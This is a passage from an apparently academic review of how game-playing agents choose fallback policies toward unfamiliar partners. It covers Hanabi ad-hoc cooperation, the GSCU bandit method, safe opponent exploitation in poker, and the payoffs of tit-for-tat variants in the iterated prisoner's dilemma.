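A designer can also choose the fallback by its average score in the training pool and let the agent abandon it once it has identified the partner. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) built such an agent in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints.

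The researchers used an evolutionary search to produce three populations of about 310 rule-based partners each. They sorted the partners into niches by how readily they give hints and how much they know about the cards they play. For each population, they chose a generalist, the policy with the best average score across all partners, and a specialist for each niche. The agent was to play the generalist policy until it was confident of its partner's niche, then switch to the specialist for that niche.

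They tested the two extremes of this design, along with an "oracle" that received the correct niche from outside the game. With partners from their own training population, the average scores were:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Oracle, told the partner's niche | 12.99 |
| Generalist, never switches | 12.25 |
| Adaptive, always plays the specialist for its estimated niche | 10.37 |

The agent gained 0.74 points with perfect identification but lost 1.88 when it tried to identify partners itself. If each wrong identification lost it about 1.88 points, the agent would have to be right roughly 72 per cent of the time to break even.

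The adaptive agent was usually wrong about its partner's niche. Each niche was 0.05 wide on both scales, but in one population the agent's estimates were off by an average of 0.11 for hints and 0.27 for knowledge of cards. Canaan and colleagues had measured each partner's habits by pairing it with a copy of itself, and they suspect that partners behaved differently with the adaptive agent. The agent's own defection had a similar effect in Example B, so the choice of fallback affects what an agent can learn about its partner as well as what it earns while it is unsure.

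Waiting longer before switching would not necessarily help. The agent measured confidence by the number of turns it had played, so it would eventually become confident about any partner. Performance after the switch hardly changed at the intermediate thresholds tested. A threshold based on how well the niche explained the partner's behaviour might have kept the agent on the generalist policy for longer, but none was tested.

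A generalist's behaviour also depends on the pool of partners that produced it. Suppose the pool contains the reciprocators and defectors from Examples A and B, and the generalist must either always cooperate or always defect. Cooperation does better on average only if reciprocators make up more than 62.5 per cent of the pool. If their share were slightly below that, the same procedure would produce an agent that defects against every stranger.

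### Greedy when sure, conservative when uncertain

*Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu et al., 2022) presents GSCU, a method that uses experience to decide when to rely on an identification. Before play, GSCU learns to represent opponents' policies as points in a continuous space and trains one response policy that takes such a point as an input. During play, it keeps a posterior over the points instead of deciding which type it faces. For each episode, it chooses between a greedy policy, which is the response based on the posterior, and a fixed conservative policy.

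An adversarial bandit algorithm chooses between the two policies. It tries both, shifts towards the one that has produced higher rewards, and doesn't rely on the rewards staying the same. Its proven bound on regret is better than the bound for following either policy alone.

The bound applies to a regret that holds fixed the policy the opponents used in each episode, so the length of an episode is crucial in the prisoner's dilemma. If an episode is a single round, this measure is close to external regret and favors defection. If an episode is a whole 100-round game, the measure includes the cooperation that an agent loses by defecting against tit-for-tat. But a partner that the agent meets once provides only one such episode, too few for a bandit to learn from. The measure would also miss the harm if a partner remembered a betrayal and opened the next game by defecting.

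The designer must also supply the conservative policy. In a competitive game, an equilibrium strategy is a natural choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection and tit-for-tat are both conservative when judged by worst-case payoff, but with a tit-for-tat partner, constant defection earns 2 points and tit-for-tat earns 100.

### Safe exploitation and its guarantee

Work on safe opponent exploitation, such as *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012), offers the strongest guarantees. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the goal as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while still earning at least the value of the game in expectation. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value is what a player can secure with an equilibrium strategy. An agent that plays the equilibrium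 strategy against a stranger gives up only the extra profit it could have made from the stranger's mistakes.

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, describe the dilemma that remains: equilibrium play is too conservative against weak opponents, but a best response to an estimated model of the opponent is unsafe if the estimate is wrong. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, address this by checking each new strategy before using it. Their agent plays repeated hands of small poker-like games as follows:

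1. It counts the opponent's actions and keeps a confidence interval for how often each occurs in similar situations.
2. It treats a habit as a weakness only when the interval lies clearly away from the equilibrium frequency.
3. It models the opponent as deviating from equilibrium by the smallest amount consistent with that evidence.
4. It calculates a response to an opponent that follows this model part of the time and otherwise plays freely.
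5. It works out how much a perfect opponent could win from the new strategy, and plays it only if that amount is within a fixed budget.

The last step doesn't use the model of the opponent, so a mistaken model can reduce the agent's profit but can't break the safety limit. Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, this agent gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for strong evidence and then switched fully. The waiting agent never switched against the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread over many decisions. An agent that immediately played a full best response to its cautious model lost 0.66 chips a hand to one of them.

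The guarantee means something different in the prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting guarantees the agent at least 0, just as equilibrium play guarantees it the value of the game in poker. But the agent now gives up mutual cooperation, rather than the profit from an opponent's mistakes. The check in step 5 also needs to change, because it measures what a perfect opponent could win, which equals what the agent could lose in poker but not in the prisoner's dilemma. A perfect partner would earn 101 points against tit-for-tat, so the unmodified check would reject tit-for-tat, even though the agent would earn 98 points in the same game.

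If the check measured the agent's own losses, the result would depend on how many rounds it covered. Suppose the budget is 0.01 points a round. In a single round, an agent that cooperates with probability q risks an expected loss of q points, so it could cooperate only 1 per cent of the time. Over 100 rounds the same budget comes to 1 point, which is what tit-for-tat risks, so the agent could play tit-for-tat from the start.

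Another form of safety lets the agent risk only what it has already won. Li and Huang describe Ganzfried and Sandholm's strategies as using a safety allowance that depends on the match's history. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma may risk only points it has already won. It starts with none, so it must defect in round 1. If its partner plays tit-for-tat, this earns 2 points, and the agent can risk losing 1 in round 2 by cooperating. The partner then cooperates from round 3 onwards, and the agent finishes with 99 points. A grim reciprocator responds to the opening defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Two agents that follow this rule never win a first point, so they defect against each other in every round.

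A zero-sum guarantee can therefore permit cooperation in a mixed-motive game, but it doesn't protect that cooperation, because an agent that always defects still counts as safe. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) designed their algorithm, M-Qubed, for general two-player games. It balances optimism, caution and responding as well as possible to its partner. They prove that it is secure in all such games, meaning that its average payoff doesn't end up below what it could guarantee itself whatever its partner does. In their experiments it also learned to cooperate with copies of itself in many games, but they don't prove that it will.

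### Leaving the game or asking a human

In some games an agent can abstain instead of defecting. If it leaves and earns nothing more, it scores the same as under mutual defection but no longer harms the partner. However, it also gives up any chance of benefiting if the partner improves. An agent that left the late reciprocator after the first defection would finish with −1 instead of the 87 points that tit-for-two-tats earns.

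Leaving is much more valuable when another partner is available. Suppose half of all partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect. An agent that plays tit-for-tat with one random partner for 100 rounds averages 49.5 points. If it can replace its partner without penalty after a defection, it meets an average of one defector before it finds a tit-for-tat player, and averages about 98 points. The advantage would shrink if every agent did this, because tit-for-tat players would pair up and stop looking, leaving a higher share of defectors among the available partners.

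Cross and colleagues tested their Hypothetical Minds agent in the eight-player version of Running With Scissors, a rock-paper-scissors game played on a grid, where an agent can choose whom to confront. It does best by confronting only opponents it expects to beat with the resources it holds, and it can avoid a player it hasn't worked out and look for one it has. Hypothetical Minds scored highest in six of the eight scenarios, but in another, a minority of opponents exploited it in one episode, which lowered its average.

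Asking a human is useful if the human knows something the agent doesn't. In Example A, an agent that knows how the partner behaves from round 11 onwards scores about 54 points more than one that copies the partner's moves. If the human takes 20 rounds to answer, the advantage falls to about 42 points. A human who has seen only the same ten moves may do no better than the agent, but one who knows who built the partner, or what the two sides agreed beforehand, could resolve the uncertainty at once. Unless the game can pause, the agent still needs a fallback while it waits for the answer.

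### The case for a fixed reciprocal rule

A sceptic can argue that an agent in the prisoner's dilemma does not need to identify its partner, and Cross and colleagues partly concede this. Tit-for-tat never loses more than 1 point over the whole game and never finishes more than 3 points behind its partner, because the partner can be at most one defection ahead. A newcomer therefore could not extract from tit-for-tat the unequal terms that one extracted from Weis and colleagues' frozen agent.

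The scores against the four partners above support much of this argument. The best possible scores average 103 points and tit-for-two-tats averages 68, so perfect identification would add about 35 points a game. Nearly all of that gain would come from games with the late defector and the random partner, whose moves don't depend on the agent's. With the two reciprocators, tit-for-two-tats scores within 4 points of the best possible result.

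A designer may not want the agent to earn the missing points, since it can get most of them only by exploiting a partner that is cooperating. Against the late defector, constant defection earns the agent 51 more points than tit-for-tat does, but leaves the partner with 102 fewer.

Reciprocity works in the prisoner's dilemma because one simple response suits many partners. Rock-paper-scissors has no such response. An agent that copies its opponent's last move loses every round to an opponent that always plays whatever beats its own last move. Random play breaks even on average against any opponent, even one that always plays rock, which an agent could beat every time with paper. In the two-player version of Running With Scissors, which is based on rock-paper-scissors, Hypothetical Minds did better than every other method in all nine scenarios. OPRE, the reinforcement-learning method that had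 scored highest in the prisoner's dilemma, earned close to nothing in any of them.

*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) identifies some games in which a fixed rule is enough. It proves that in a class of symmetric games it calls unexploitable, no opponent can do better in the long run than a player using a certain rule of imitation. But an unbeatable rule can still earn very little. For example, an agent that always defects never finishes behind its partner, yet it earns 2 points with a reciprocator from which it could have earned 100.

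How much an agent gains from identifying its partner varies between cooperative games. In Hanabi, the generalist already earned 94 per cent of the oracle's score. Cross and colleagues found larger differences in a kitchen divided between two cooks, where the best division of work depends on which side the agent is on and whether its partner is skilled or does nothing. Agents trained with one another using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did moderately well with a skilled partner and very badly with an unhelpful one. Hypothetical Minds did better than the other methods with every partner. Its advantage over other language-model agents was greatest when the partner did useful work, which suggests it gained from adapting to the partner as well as from being a better cook.

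### Incentives to appear unfamiliar

Once partners know how an agent treats strangers, some may choose to look like strangers. The table shows how much a partner earns over 100 rounds against each fallback policy.

| Agent's fallback policy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner defects at random in 40% of rounds | Best the partner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 100 | 109 | 151 |
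| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 61 | 101 |
| Always defect | −1 | −60 | 0 |

If the agent cooperates with reciprocators it recognises and defects against defectors it recognises, a known defector scores almost nothing. But if the agent always cooperates with strangers, the defector can mix in enough cooperation to fit no known type and score 140. Even a partner the agent would have recognised as a reciprocator gains by disguising itself. Partners also gain from a disguise, though less, if the agent plays tit-for-two-tats with strangers. If it plays tit-for-tat, a disguise is useless, because a partner can score at most 101, which it gets by cooperating until the last round.

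A harsh fallback removes the reward for disguise, but it also harms honest newcomers. A partner might seem unfamiliar only because its designers trained it differently. If the agent always defects against strangers, such a partner loses 1 point instead of earning 100, and the agent gives up 98. The newcomer could protect itself by behaving exactly like a type on the agent's list, but only if it knew the list.

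Forgiving at random avoids part of this conflict. Suppose the agent plays tit-for-tat but overlooks each defection with probability 1/3. A partner that defects once saves 1 point but loses an average of 1.33 in the next round, so defecting before the last round lowers its score. Defecting would raise its score only if the agent forgave more than half of all defections. This policy earns about 84 points with the late reciprocator, nearly as many as tit-for-two-tats. But against a partner that always defects, it loses an average of 34 points, compared with 2 for tit-for-two-tats, because it keeps forgiving about a third of the defections.
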